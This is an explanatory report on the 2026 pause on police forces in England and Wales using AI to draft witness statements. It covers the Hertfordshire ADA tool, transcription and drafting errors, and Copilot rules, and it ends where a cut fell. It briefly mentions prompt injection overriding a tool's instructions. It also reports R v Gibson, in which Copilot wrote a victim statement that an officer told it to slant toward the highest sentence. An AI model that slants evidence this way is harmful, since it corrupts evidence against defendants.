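# The 2026 pause on police use of AI to draft court statements in England and Wales

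## What is a court statement, and who controls how police write one?

In early June 2026 Alex Murray, interim director of a new national centre called PoliceAI, said he had told several police forces in England and Wales to stop using commercial AI tools to prepare court statements until the tools had passed a proper assessment. A court statement is a signed written account by a witness, victim or police officer that can be used as evidence in a criminal case. Police and lawyers usually call it a witness statement, and officers record it on a standard form, the MG11. Investigators, prosecutors and defence lawyers work from these statements, often long before the witness testifies in court, and in many cases the witness never does.

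In its guidance *Working with victims and witnesses* (2013, last updated in April 2026), the College of Policing, the professional body for police, defines a witness as anyone other than the defendant who is likely to give evidence in court. The definition therefore includes every victim, as well as any officer who describes an arrest or a search.

### What goes on form MG11

*The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025), as amended in April 2026, set only a few requirements for a written statement. It must start with the witness's name, and their age if they are under 18, and it must include a declaration of truth and the witness's signature. In the declaration, the witness affirms that the statement is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and accepts that it would be an offence to include anything they know to be false or do not believe. If the witness cannot read, someone else must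 read the statement to them and sign a declaration that they have done so.

Convention also affects how police write a statement. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, a study of one AI tool in Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) describe the MG11 as the voice of the witness, in their own words and comparable to testimony in court. Officers are often told to record what the witness has "seen, heard and felt", so the language differs from that of a formal report. If an offender swore while making a threat, the statement should include the swearing, although most transcription software removes it automatically.

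### How a statement can replace a live witness

Witnesses in criminal trials ordinarily give evidence aloud, and the other side can question them. Section 9 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967* allows a written statement to replace this testimony when nobody objects. The witness must have signed the statement and declared that it is true, and the side relying on it must send a copy to every other party before the hearing. A defendant then normally has seven business days to object, and the prosecutor must enclose a notice explaining that right. If nobody objects by the deadline, the statement is admissible to the same extent as spoken evidence from the witness. The parties can also agree to admit it sooner. The court can still order the witness to attend.

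A defendant who allows a statement into evidence does not concede that it is true. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether to charge the more serious cases and prosecutes them, reminds its lawyers in its guidance *Admitting Evidence Under Sections 9 and 10 Criminal Justice Act 1967* that such evidence is not conclusive and that the other side can still dispute its value. The CPS reserves the procedure mainly for simple cases and for evidence nobody is likely to contest, such as a photographer's statement, a drugs analysis, or the account of an owner who knows nothing about how the offence happened. Prosecutors may prefer to call a witness whose evidence is central to the case.

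If the defence objects, the witness normally has to come to court, and the jury does not see the written statement. The statement still matters because a witness whose oral evidence differs substantially from it may have to look at it again in the witness box, as Filby (2014) notes in *Digital Witness Statement*, on a national process for taking statements on computers. Filby also separates authenticity from accuracy, because a signature ties a document to the person who made it but does not guarantee the quality of the evidence.

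### Officers as authors

A police officer usually writes a witness's statement by asking questions, turning the answers into a first-person narrative and giving it to the witness to check and sign. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) point out in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that no rule expressly requires witnesses to draft their own statements, and that statements commonly contain phrases such as "account taken over the phone and statement read back to me". The practice is acceptable so long as the statement reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence. It must also keep to facts, without unauthorised opinion or legal argument, and the witness must read it, or hear it read, before signing it as true.

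The Home Office's *Witness statements* (2017), now-archived guidance for immigration investigators, told officers to use the witness's words "as far as possible" and to allow corrections before the witness signed. Officers had to write their own statements themselves, and nobody else could contribute to the content or influence it.

Sometimes the officer writes the statement after the interview. Filby recorded in 2014 that the CPS accepted this in complex investigations. The officer took extensive notes, typed up the account elsewhere and brought it back for the witness to review, correct and sign. The document had to disclose that the officer had typed it in the witness's absence, the officer had to keep the notes, and the practice was not to become the default. The CPS also generally discouraged templates, because stock wording can put things into a statement that did not come from the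 witness. It was particularly wary of templates that included the "points to prove", which are the facts the prosecution must establish for a given offence. These concerns apply to AI drafting with little change.

Officers who write statements by hand do not always record accurately what witnesses say. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared 15 handwritten statements from two forces, most of them about thefts, with transcripts of the recorded interviews. All 15 departed from what the witness had said. The share of consistent details ranged from 19% to 87%, and omissions were the most common error. Thirteen statements contained details the witness had never mentioned, not counting background facts the officer already knew. One witness spoke of a "few of the lads", but the officer wrote "gang of youths". Another could not hear what people were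 saying, but was recorded as recalling the conversation. One officer added that nothing had obstructed the witness's view, which could be important if the defence disputed an identification.

The sample is small, and the recordings came from an older evaluation of police interviewing that forces chose to join, so the percentages can't be applied to policing today. But the witnesses had signed all 15 statements as accurate, and Milne and colleagues also cite research in which witnesses failed to detect changes to their own accounts. A witness's signature is therefore a weaker safeguard than the law's reliance on it might suggest, whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

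### What a large language model does

The tools at issue in 2026 use a large language model, an AI system that generates text, for part of this drafting. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, from which it learns statistical patterns in which words tend to follow others. A user then gives it a prompt, which contains an instruction and any material to work from, such as an interview transcript. The model generates a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the draft is complete.

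That procedure does not confine the output to what the transcript supports. If accounts of burglaries often mention broken glass, the model may add a sentence about broken glass even when the witness saw none. A detail that sounds plausible but is false or has no basis in the source material is called a hallucination. Developers can reduce the problem by connecting the model to a collection of documents and giving those documents priority over what it learned in training, but Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) caution in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* that hallucinations can still occur.

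### From interview to sentence

After the witness signs the statement, police add it to the case file, the bundle of statements, summaries and forms they send to prosecutors. The Home Office's *Criminal casefiles* (2025) sets out what each form is for. An officer writes the case summary, form MG5, for the first hearing in the magistrates' court. The defence receives a copy, and if the defendant pleads guilty, the summary forms the basis of the prosecution case. A court may therefore sentence someone based on a police summary without hearing from any witnesses.

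Police can charge less serious offences themselves, or deal with them by a caution or penalty notice. They send files on more serious offences to the CPS. Calder and colleagues explain that the prosecutor considers whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution. The prosecutor usually has to judge the witness from written evidence at this point, so the decision depends heavily on how the statement is worded.

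An investigation also produces relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on, including interview notes and draft statements. Some of it may help the defendant. The defence learns of this material through a process called disclosure. A police disclosure officer lists ordinary items on form MG6C and sensitive ones on form MG6D, which are known as disclosure schedules, and reports separately on anything that might undermine the prosecution or assist the defence. Prosecutors use these lists to decide what the defence must receive, and may ask a court for permission to withhold a sensitive item. The schedule matters to anyone who doubts a statement's wording, because the officer's notes may be the only record of what the witness originally said.

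All cases against adults start in the magistrates' court, and more than 90% of criminal cases also finish there. A guilty plea takes the case straight to sentencing. If the defendant pleads not guilty, a district judge or lay magistrates hear the trial without a jury, or the case goes to the Crown Court, where a jury decides guilt and a judge decides questions of law. A Crown Court judge can send the jury out while deciding whether to admit disputed evidence. Magistrates who exclude evidence have to disregard something they have already seen or heard, and Calder and colleagues warn that it could still influence them.

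A victim personal statement is the victim's own account of how the crime affected them physically, emotionally, financially or in any other way. Police can record it on an MG11, but it is meant to describe harm, whereas the evidential statement helps to prove what happened. Making one is voluntary, and under the 2014 process officers were to offer victims the chance without pressuring them. The defence also sees the statement. Judges and magistrates can take it into account when sentencing, so its wording matters even when nobody disputes the defendant's guilt.

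### Who decides how police work

England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, each under a chief constable or, in London, a commissioner, who makes the force's operational decisions, including which AI tools to use. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (9 June 2026) places responsibility for deciding when and how a force uses AI on its chief officer. That officer answers to a locally elected police and crime commissioner until the government abolishes and replaces those posts.

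Several national bodies influence chief officers but do not command them. Chief constables agree common policy through the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). The College of Policing develops professional standards and hosts PoliceAI, which tests tools and advises forces on them. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, influences chief officers largely through funding. It has given forces more than £50 million in direct grants for AI projects since the 2024 election, and the government has announced a further £115 million over three years for AI and automation.

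The NPCC, the Home Office and the CPS agreed a standard format for case files, so an MG11 statement from Cornwall looks much like one from Northumbria. Individual forces have had more control over how officers fill in the form. Filby's 2014 process let each force choose how to capture a statement, provided the result met the national standard.

The CPS is independent of the police. Its lawyers decide which statements to put forward under section 9, and under CPS guidance only prosecutors may edit witness statements. They can also return a file with an action plan in which they request clarification or more evidence. A force that adopts a new way of writing statements therefore needs prosecutors to accept the results, although the CPS does not choose police software.

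## What exactly were forces told in June 2026?

No order, letter or policy telling forces to stop using AI for court statements has become public. Almost everything publicly known about the pause comes from one Financial Times report of 6 June 2026, Robert Wright's *Police in England and Wales told to halt AI use*, in which Murray argued that forces needed safeguards before automating justice tasks. The article is paywalled, so most of its details have reached the public through other outlets' summaries, which differ on how many forces Murray contacted and how firm he was with them.

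### What Murray said

The fullest summary is IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. Several forces had begun using commercially available AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had finished assessing the tools. Murray told the newspaper that he had stepped in at some forces to stop this. He said forces had to "slow it down a bit" and that any technology they used in criminal justice had to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard courts require for a criminal conviction. In the remarks that other outlets repeated, he did not say what error rate would meet that standard.

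AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, adds that the tools helped turn interviews into court statements. Murray also warned forces against using AI for other tasks, including disclosure schedules.

He was more favourable towards AI that searches CCTV for a suspect, sorts large amounts of digital evidence or helps officers review child abuse images, which could reduce their exposure to distressing material. According to AI Directory, he wanted clear rules, testing and training for these uses too. He does not seem to have explained publicly why they are safer. One likely reason is that an officer can check a CCTV match by watching the clip, whereas an AI-drafted sentence in a signed statement is itself the evidence, and a prosecutor who reads it may never hear the interview it came from.

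Murray was worried about hallucination and gave the example of a West Midlands Police dossier that included a football match Copilot had invented. The trade publication Police Professional reported in *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. On that account, the pause was a precaution.

### One order or several interventions?

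The evidence points to separate interventions at several forces rather than a single order to all 43. IBTimes UK reports that Murray intervened "in some cases", AI Directory refers to "some forces", and Police Professional refers to several. AI Brief's *UK rape convictions reviewed after detective allegedly used AI chatbot for paperwork* (2026) summarises a Financial Times follow-up of 18 June about a detective in Derbyshire, and says PoliceAI had "asked some forces to pause". These accounts all seem to derive from the same newspaper's reporting, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

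The idea of a national ban comes from headlines and opening lines. The Financial Times headline referred to police in England and Wales without saying how many forces. IBTimes UK opened by saying that forces across both countries were under orders to halt. It later called the intervention a "directive", although nothing it quotes from Murray amounts to one.

Outlets differ on whether Murray ordered, told or asked forces to stop. The difference matters because an order implies an authority that a request does not need. None of these accounts quotes what he said to a chief constable, so the exact terms remain unknown. They also omit the dates of his interventions and the names of the forces. Hertfordshire had tried an AI tool for witness statements, but no published account links that trial to Murray's interventions.

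Murray may have written to forces privately. If he did, PoliceAI and its partners did not publicise it when the centre launched on 10 June, four days after the newspaper report. The NPCC's long release, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), included statements from Murray, the policing minister and the heads of the NPCC and the College of Policing, but none of them mentioned the pause. Nor did the government's own launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

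### Drafting, transcription and Copilot

Murray's reported remarks concern tools that turn an interview into a statement. Transcription software only writes down what people said. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 June, the Home Office still listed the transcription of witness statements among the most promising uses of AI. It also expected PoliceAI to pilot transcription and translation tools during its first year. Murray therefore probably did not mean that all transcription should stop. But a force that stopped using a product that both transcribes and drafts may have lost transcription too.

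It is harder to tell whether the pause covered Copilot. Forces get Microsoft's assistant through a national software agreement, and an officer can paste an interview transcript into it and ask for a statement. Copilot is plainly a commercial tool. Yet according to IBTimes UK, Murray told the Financial Times that all forces had "a good policy" on its use, under which officers must check everything it produces. He seemed to be describing a current arrangement rather than one he had just suspended.

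Others in government were less confident that the arrangement was adequate. The Home Office's plans for PoliceAI's first year, set out in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, included establishing "appropriate governance and safeguards" for Copilot. In her speech, *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Sarah Jones, then policing minister, said the West Midlands error showed the risk of too little training and too few safeguards, and warned that AI models "will always hallucinate". An officer who followed the news that week could not have been certain whether drafting a statement in Copilot was still allowed.

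The warning about disclosure schedules was awkward for the government too. Jones named preparing those schedules as one of the slow desk jobs that AI could speed up, and announced pilots in up to 10 forces to help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. The two positions are compatible if, as Murray said, his interventions were aimed at unassessed tools and not at automating the task.

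### Can PoliceAI give a chief constable orders?

Nothing in the published arrangements gives PoliceAI that power. The Home Office said in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that decisions about AI would stay with chief officers. PoliceAI is not to make ethical judgements about whether a force should use a tool, or operational decisions based on what a tool produces. Its job is to give chief officers evidence and resources to decide what to buy and deploy.

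The government created the centre without new legislation. The Home Office funds it through a grant to the College of Policing under section 57 of the Police Act 1996, which allows the Home Secretary to pay for services that promote police efficiency and effectiveness. The grant agreement sets the centre's annual objectives. Its director answers to the College's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary, and chief constables have no role in this reporting line.

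Murray's intervention is therefore best understood as professional advice that a chief constable could have refused, though no account reports that any did. He led the NPCC's work on AI and had been a temporary chief constable and a threat director at the National Crime Agency, which gave him considerable standing to offer that advice. A chief constable who ignored it would have had to explain that choice if a case later went wrong.

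PoliceAI also has influence over forces. It can help them with set-up and training costs, and Jones said it would be able to subsidise software licences directly. It will work on national purchasing with BlueLight Commercial, which handles commercial matters for police. PoliceAI will also run a public register of AI tools. The government expects every chief constable to complete it and has promised to act against any who do not, although it has not said how. Forces therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with the centre, but none of these arrangements gives PoliceAI the power to ban software.

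### From an NPCC project to a national centre

PoliceAI grew out of the NPCC's AI portfolio, a team the Home Office funded to support Murray, the chiefs' lead on AI. In an answer to Parliament on 11 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), Jones said this work had produced a playbook and a covenant on responsible use. Murray also worked with the College on Authorised Professional Practice, its official guidance for police.

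The government announced the national centre in its Police Reform White Paper in January 2026. Staff began setting it up in April, with Murray as interim director, and it formally launched on 10 June with around 50 employees, according to the NPCC. It is due to move into a planned National Police Service. Murray's interventions became public before the launch, and he may have made some of them while the centre was being set up or in his NPCC role.

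One argument for a central body is that it avoids duplicated work. Jones explained that most AI products rely on the same small set of underlying models, so it would be pointless for 43 forces to check each model separately for accuracy and bias. PoliceAI is to do this once for everyone. Its AI Lab will assess commercial and open-source models and provide a "sandbox", a separate environment where police can test and adjust a model before using it in real work. Forces or other national services will normally run the tools themselves. The Police Digital Service, which already handles cyber security for policing nationally, will continue to check the tools' security.

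The centre also has a mandate to get AI into use quickly. The NPCC announced that one of the centre's first projects is a tool that prepares and quality-checks case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. PoliceAI is therefore urging caution over commercial products while developing its own tool for closely related paperwork. That is reasonable if its tool faces a stricter assessment than the products Murray stopped. But the centre has an interest in the outcome, because the government expects it to free up millions of hours of police time. The government has promised independent testing of AI models for accuracy and bias in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

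Reports give the centre's budget as anything from £75 million to £140 million, largely because they confuse PoliceAI with the wider programme. PoliceAI itself has £75 million over three years, which Jones called a minimum. The £115 million in the white paper is for police AI and automation more broadly. According to the Home Office's breakdown in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, it also pays for software that redacts video and audio, automation of routine data processing, help with non-emergency calls and 40 live facial recognition units. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million, which the government rounded to £140 million at the launch.

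The confusion began on 27 January, when the police website Science & Technology in Policing published *New £115m AI centre for policing* (2026), which implied that the centre would receive the whole sum. AI Directory repeated the mistake in June. The £75 million appears to be part of the £115 million, which would leave about £40 million for the other projects, so adding the two figures would probably count the £75 million twice.

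### What has happened since June

By early December 2026 no public announcement had lifted the pause, narrowed it or turned it into a formal national policy. Murray had tied it to a proper assessment of the tools, but no end date or list of approved drafting tools has appeared. Testing is the most likely route to resuming AI drafting, since the College of Policing's *National innovation landscape* (2026), published in August, gives PoliceAI's lab the job of building, testing and assuring AI tools before forces deploy them. A force could also have resumed AI drafting after a private assurance from PoliceAI, and the public would not necessarily know.

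The closest thing to a written national rule dates from 25 August and applies only to Copilot. It appears in *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), the College of Policing's announcement of a roughly ten-minute online course developed with PoliceAI. The announcement bars officers and staff from using Copilot to create, review, edit or generate material that forms part of the evidential process, unless they have specific approval "under the relevant governance arrangements".

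This is a tougher position than the one Murray described in June, when he spoke of force policies that required officers to check Copilot's output. It is also broader than a pause on drafting, because it covers reviewing and editing and is addressed to staff in every force. It clearly covers court statements. But the announcement does not specify whether the force itself or a national body can give approval, and it does not address specialist products that draft statements. The announcement is also only a summary of training, which the College of Policing presents as available to officers without saying that they have to take it.

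According to the same announcement, a Copilot Centre of Excellence would launch in the autumn, where forces would share prompts, good practice and lessons learned. Jones had said in June that Microsoft and Kent Police would be partners in it. The policy therefore encourages the use of Copilot for administrative work but bars its use for evidence unless someone approves an exception.

The government moved towards more automation of disclosure within six weeks of Murray's warning. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, published on 14 July, the Home Office accepted key recommendations from a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, including legislation to allow AI in the review of evidence. Officers currently process files manually and summarise each one that could be relevant. PoliceAI is to pilot tools that generate these summaries automatically, with the aim of extending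 them to all forces in 2027. The Home Office also agreed to set up a national forum of police, prosecutors, judges and officials to oversee disclosure technology.

Murray supported the plan. He called disclosure "an essential safeguard" and said forces should have tools that had been "rigorously tested" and were backed by national standards and oversight. His support is consistent with his position in June, but it means his warning about disclosure schedules was never a settled objection to using AI for disclosure. The Starmer government, which has since left office, had committed to the legislation.

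The Court of Appeal commented on police use of AI, independently of PoliceAI, in *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September. An officer had told Copilot to write a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence, and the court said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way". Dolan and Hill argue that the judges were criticising the corruption of evidence, not the use of AI itself. On that reading, the remark does not forbid a tool that drafts neutrally from an interview, and it neither extends nor replaces the June pause.

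Law Gazette reports on a different appeal, about a complainant who had used AI to prepare for a rape trial. The judges in that case suggested that the NPCC, the CPS and the committee responsible for the Criminal Procedure Rules might consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings, if they were not already doing so.

In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Simon Thorne (2026), a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, commented on Murray's remarks from June and did not report a new order. The article first appeared on The Conversation, a website for academic commentary. Police Professional republished it on 25 August, coincidentally the day the College announced its Copilot course, and the news site Nation.Cymru did so on 24 October. On either date, readers could mistake its opening line, that forces "have been told to pause some uses" of generative AI,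 for news of a second instruction.

PoliceAI's public register could eventually show which forces use drafting tools. The Home Office wants it to set out what each tool does, why police use it, what the risks are and how forces reduce them. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026. The register may still have gaps, because the Home Office expects the rules on what forces must disclose to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law.

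## How does an AI tool turn an interview into a statement, and which forces used one?

The best-documented statement-drafting tool in England and Wales is ADA, the Anathem Digital Assistant. Hertfordshire Constabulary developed it with the software company Anathem and tried it on domestic abuse cases. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, who evaluated the first version, report that it produced a draft MG11 about two to three minutes after an interview. ADA also wrote a summary for whoever took over the case and arranged information for a domestic abuse risk assessment (DARA), though the officer still had to judge the risk. The witness's account could change at any of the several steps between the interview and the signed statement.

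### Recording the interview

ADA worked with Rapid Video Response, which Hertfordshire uses to deal with non-urgent domestic abuse reports by video call instead of sending officers to the victim. An officer interviewed the victim on the call, and ADA used the audio. Officers told victims that AI would transcribe the conversation and generate a statement, and the statement also declared that officers had used AI.

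ADA used only the audio, so a bruise or a smashed door could not appear in the draft unless someone mentioned it. Some officers asked victims to list their injuries aloud. Another preferred to mention them in conversation, with remarks such as "I can see you've got a bruise". That gets the injury into the transcript, but it means the officer describes it before the victim does.

ADA also affected how some officers asked questions. One followed the order of the five-part statement format so that the draft would need less editing, while others worried that this could make interviews "quite robotic". Most of the officers who spoke to the evaluators said they could pay more attention to the victim when they did not have to type notes. But ADA produced nothing until the interview was over, so officers might discover a gap only then, whereas an officer who writes the statement during the interview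 can ask about it straight away.

### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition software converts the recording into a transcript. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that its research project ran with the NPCC and the Home Office in November 2025. One participant said that transcription is less accurate in conditions such as regional accents, strong emotion, whispering, background noise and several people speaking. A call from a domestic abuse victim could easily involve most of these.

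Early versions of ADA picked up background noise and replaced swear words with asterisks. They also inserted random words into transcripts, including "Akhilesh Yadav", the name of an Indian politician. The developers fixed these faults quickly, but their changes to the code caused other errors.

Engineers usually measure a transcript's accuracy by its word error rate. They count the words that the software substitutes, omits or inserts, and divide the total by the number of words in a correct transcript. A rate of 5% means about 50 errors in a 1,000-word interview. Every error has the same weight, so dropping "not" from "I did not see a knife" counts the same as dropping an "um". Ogbonna and colleagues conclude that police should not rely on word error rate alone, and that experts need to examine how serious the errors are.

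The software must also work out who said what, a task called diarisation. It divides the audio where the speaker changes and labels each part. An officer might ask, "He had a knife?" and the witness might answer, "I don't know." If the software attributes both lines to the witness, the witness seems to have mentioned a knife, even though every word in the transcript may be correct. ADA's developers had to adjust it to focus on one voice at each end of the call.

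Some transcription tools pass the text to a large language model to correct wording and speaker labels, but this can make the transcript less accurate. Calder and colleagues cite research in which the model introduced more new errors without extra training for the task. The corrected transcript may also read more smoothly than the raw one, making errors harder for an officer to notice.

Translation adds another stage if the witness does not speak English. A translation tool may soften an insult or mistranslate an idiom, and the language model then drafts the statement as if the translated words were the witness's own. Calder and colleagues point out that an officer might use a service such as Google Translate before generating a statement without telling the people who later rely on it.

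### From transcript to first-person draft

Along with the transcript, the language model needs an instruction to write a first-person account of the relevant events in chronological order. People rarely describe a frightening experience that way. They go back to earlier events, correct themselves and mention people who have nothing to do with the offence. The model therefore has to select, reorder and rephrase what they said, and it can make mistakes in each task.

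Officers found that ADA introduced everyone the victim had mentioned, even people with no connection to the offence, such as a new partner, but sometimes missed important evidence in complex cases. It also tended to group similar offences, so the account jumped back and forth in time. If an officer didn't correct this, a reader could be misled about whether a threat came before or after an assault.

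Rewording is harder to spot because the meaning may stay roughly the same. ADA put the word "insidious" in one statement, but the officer knew the victim had not said it. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may remove emotion from an account, or give someone the wrong pronoun because of a stereotype about their job. If several officers at the same incident use the same tool, it could also turn their separate recollections into almost identical statements.

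ADA indicated sources of risk and passages relevant to the "points to prove" for an offence. Officers wanted the second version to show which parts of the transcript covered each point once they had chosen the offence. They also asked for a page where they could check names, places and times before ADA drafted anything, which would stop some errors from spreading into several documents.

The checking page would be a clear improvement. The list of points to prove carries the same risk as the templates that worried the CPS. It may improve the evidence if it helps an officer notice an unanswered question, but if the model uses it to select material for the draft, the model could leave out details that help the defendant.

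### The officer's check and the witness's signature

The officer then checks and corrects the draft. ADA provided text boxes for anything the audio had missed, such as the witness's demeanour. One officer described writing the part about the effect on the victim in this way, so that the victim's emotion came across. Such additions may make a statement more complete, but they come from the officer, and the witness needs to recognise that when reading the statement.

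An officer who checks the draft from memory may not notice an invented detail that fits the rest of the story. Comparing the draft with the recording is safer but slower. More accurate software does not necessarily solve this problem. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), which announced the results of a large research project on AI in criminal justice, warned that people may stop checking a tool's output as it approaches perfect accuracy. The few remaining errors would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

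A drafting tool can make checking easier by showing where each piece of information came from. At the November workshop, participants who tried a tool for summarising police video preferred bullet points with timestamps to a polished narrative. An MG11 has to be a continuous account, but a tool could still link each sentence to the relevant moment in the recording.

The witness reads the final version and signs it electronically. Under Hertfordshire's procedure, officers were supposed to stay in contact with the victim from the interview until the signature, but they sometimes ended the call and got back in touch once the statement was ready. Any delay gives the witness more time to forget exactly what they said. One officer was confident the statement would be accurate because both the officer and the witness had read it, but Milne and colleagues' findings on handwritten statements give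 reason to doubt this.

ADA creates more records than an officer with a notebook. When a case goes to court, police have to disclose that the first transcript exists and provide any amended version so that both sides can see the changes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected at least three additional documents per case. The officer would have to tell the CPS about them, then redact and supply them on request. This is extra work, but if police keep the audio and every version, a defence lawyer can trace a disputed sentence back to what the witness said, which is often impossible with a handwritten statement.

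### A fixed instruction or a request to Copilot

When an officer drafts a statement in Copilot, the language model does much the same work as the one in ADA. The main difference is that the officer decides what to ask Copilot for, whereas ADA generated a set range of documents without the officer having to write a request.

The wording of the officer's request can change the statement. "Put this account in chronological order" is fairly neutral, but "make the threat clear" makes the model more likely to emphasise one part of the interview. The officer's request in *R v Gibson* went much further. An officer can also keep asking for revisions, and the finished statement will not show which requests led to which changes.

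Calder and colleagues argue that if police cannot provide the prompts and replies, a court may question whose account the statement gives. They found no consensus on how police should record and disclose this material. A purpose-built tool can automatically store the audio, transcript, instruction and drafts together. With Copilot, the records kept depend on how the force has configured the software and what the officer saves.

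A language model's output is also difficult to reproduce. These models usually choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same transcript and instruction can produce a different draft each time. Running the request again therefore cannot prove what happened the first time. Calder and colleagues recommend assessing reliability statistically, which in practice means running many interviews through the tool, some more than once, and measuring how often errors occur.

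Those measurements are much more useful when every officer uses the same fixed instruction. If each officer writes a different request, testers can infer little about one officer's statements from a good result for another. A badly worded fixed instruction would introduce the same bias into every case, but testers have a reasonable chance of finding a fault that occurs throughout a large sample. They may never see an unusual request that one officer typed into Copilot.

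Police also need to record the tool's version and settings, because a test of one version may not apply to the next, as when corrections to ADA introduced new errors. Even with good records, police may be unable to reproduce a draft if the supplier has withdrawn the old version or gone out of business. Fixed instructions do not fully protect against misuse either. In a prompt injection attack, someone adds text that overrides the developer's instructions with different ones.

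An AI assistant built for police may be unsuitable for drafting statements. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* describes CoPA, which uses OpenAI technology in a secure police system to help officers with questions about law, procedure and evidence. CoPA draws only on nationally agreed sources, including the College, the CPS and the government's website, which reduces the risk that officers will get unreliable legal guidance from the internet. Turning an interview into an accurate statement is a different task, and this does not show that CoPA could do it.

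### How many tools are in use?

No national statistics show how many forces use AI, as the trade association techUK has noted. The most comprehensive public source is a map of AI tools by PROBabLE Futures, the university research project behind the November workshop. It covers systems that learn from data, including facial recognition and crime prediction as well as language models.

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), which reported the interim results in December 2025, identified 58 tools that police and other criminal justice bodies were using, testing or developing. Of these, 43 were relevant to the investigation stage, where police take witness statements, and 13 of those could generate new content. Interviewees described trials of tools for generating statements, transcribing, translating and suggesting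 questions for witnesses. Of these generative tools, ADA had a published evaluation, while evidence on the others was limited.

Taka and colleagues searched public sources and carried out 16 interviews, plus three follow-ups. They spoke to nine police officers from seven forces. Many forces were not represented because some people refused, did not reply or withdrew. The researchers acknowledge that there may be many more tools they do not know about. They also promised interviewees anonymity, which limits what they can report about individual forces.

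By June 2026 the map had grown to 70 tools. Northumbria University, which leads the project, counted 27 as live and about 34 as in trials or pilots. Commercial vendors supplied 52% of the tools. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* that 28 of the 70 could generate content. The interim figure was about 15 of 58 (26%).

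This suggests rapid growth in generative AI, but the numbers do not measure adoption precisely. The researchers may have discovered tools that police were already using, or learned more about what a known tool could do. The map also counts tools, not users, so one entry might represent a small experiment in a single force or software available to thousands of officers.

*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the report accompanying the updated map, examines the risks of feeding one AI system's output into another. Statement drafting often works this way. A speech recognition error can enter the draft and then an AI-generated case summary, and a reader of the summary would have to go back through two documents to find its source.

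### What individual forces have disclosed

Hertfordshire provides the clearest evidence of a force using AI to draft witness statements, though the published record is limited. The force's trial of ADA was on hold when Walley and Glasspoole-Bird studied it between December 2024 and March 2025. They analysed statements from test interviews or closed cases, so their evaluation does not show whether any court received a statement drafted by ADA. By the time they finished, a completely revised second version of ADA was ready for its first trials. They say other forces had recently joined its development but do not name them.

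South Yorkshire Police developed a different kind of tool with the AI company Fuzzy Labs, Microsoft and Sheffield Hallam University. According to the Office of Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund*, the prototype summarised cases, assessed evidence and flagged inconsistencies. It also reviewed officers' own MG11s and highlighted passages that needed more detail. The project team used freely available language models inside the force's systems to avoid depending on a commercial supplier. They later tried the tool with Derbyshire Constabulary.

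According to its published description, this tool reviews statements and does not write them from interviews. But an officer who follows its suggestion to expand a passage may still change the evidence. The project's published results do not mention the Derbyshire detective whom police are investigating for allegedly using an AI chatbot.

Some forces have disclosed their use of AI in answers to freedom of information requests. In February 2026, Cleveland Police (2026) told a requester who had asked about the previous calendar year that "we do not use AI to transcribe witness statements". The requester had asked only about transcription, although the later questions referred to "AI-generated witness statements". The answer is good evidence that Cleveland had no approved AI transcription for statements, but weaker evidence about drafting, because an officer could type notes into a chatbot without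 transcribing any audio.

Two other answers show that officers had access to suitable software, but not whether they used it to write witness statements. Avon and Somerset Police said that Copilot Chat was available throughout the force, but that the force had no central list of the departments using it. The force's policy on acceptable use was still a draft, though staff could read it. British Transport Police, a specialist force outside the 43 territorial ones, also named Copilot and required staff to seek approval for new uses of AI.

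Wider surveys also don't show how often officers used generative AI for evidence. Content Guru's *UK police forces risk missing AI opportunities* (2025) reported that 59.5% of forces were trying or using generative AI, mostly for back-office administration through products such as Copilot. Content Guru sells customer contact technology and has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but its figure came from freedom of information data. The figure suggests that generative AI was already common in police offices by late 2025.

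The government has been similarly vague about transcription. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a February 2026 letter to another member of the House of Lords, the government whip Lord Katz (2026) wrote that some forces were converting interviews into text for case files, but he did not name them. A force that transcribes interviews automatically may still have officers write the statements.

Neither the press reports nor these records identify a force that Murray told to stop. Hertfordshire's trial had already paused about 18 months before his intervention became public. The forces he told to stop may include the unnamed ones that joined the work on ADA, or forces using other commercial products.

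## How accurate were the statements in the Hertfordshire trial?

ADA's drafts had few spelling mistakes, but they included details that nobody had given, left out evidence and used words the witnesses would not have chosen. How often this happened is unknown. The Open University evaluation by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, completed in March 2025, appears to be the only published study of the tool, and it gives no error rate.

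### How the evaluators tested ADA

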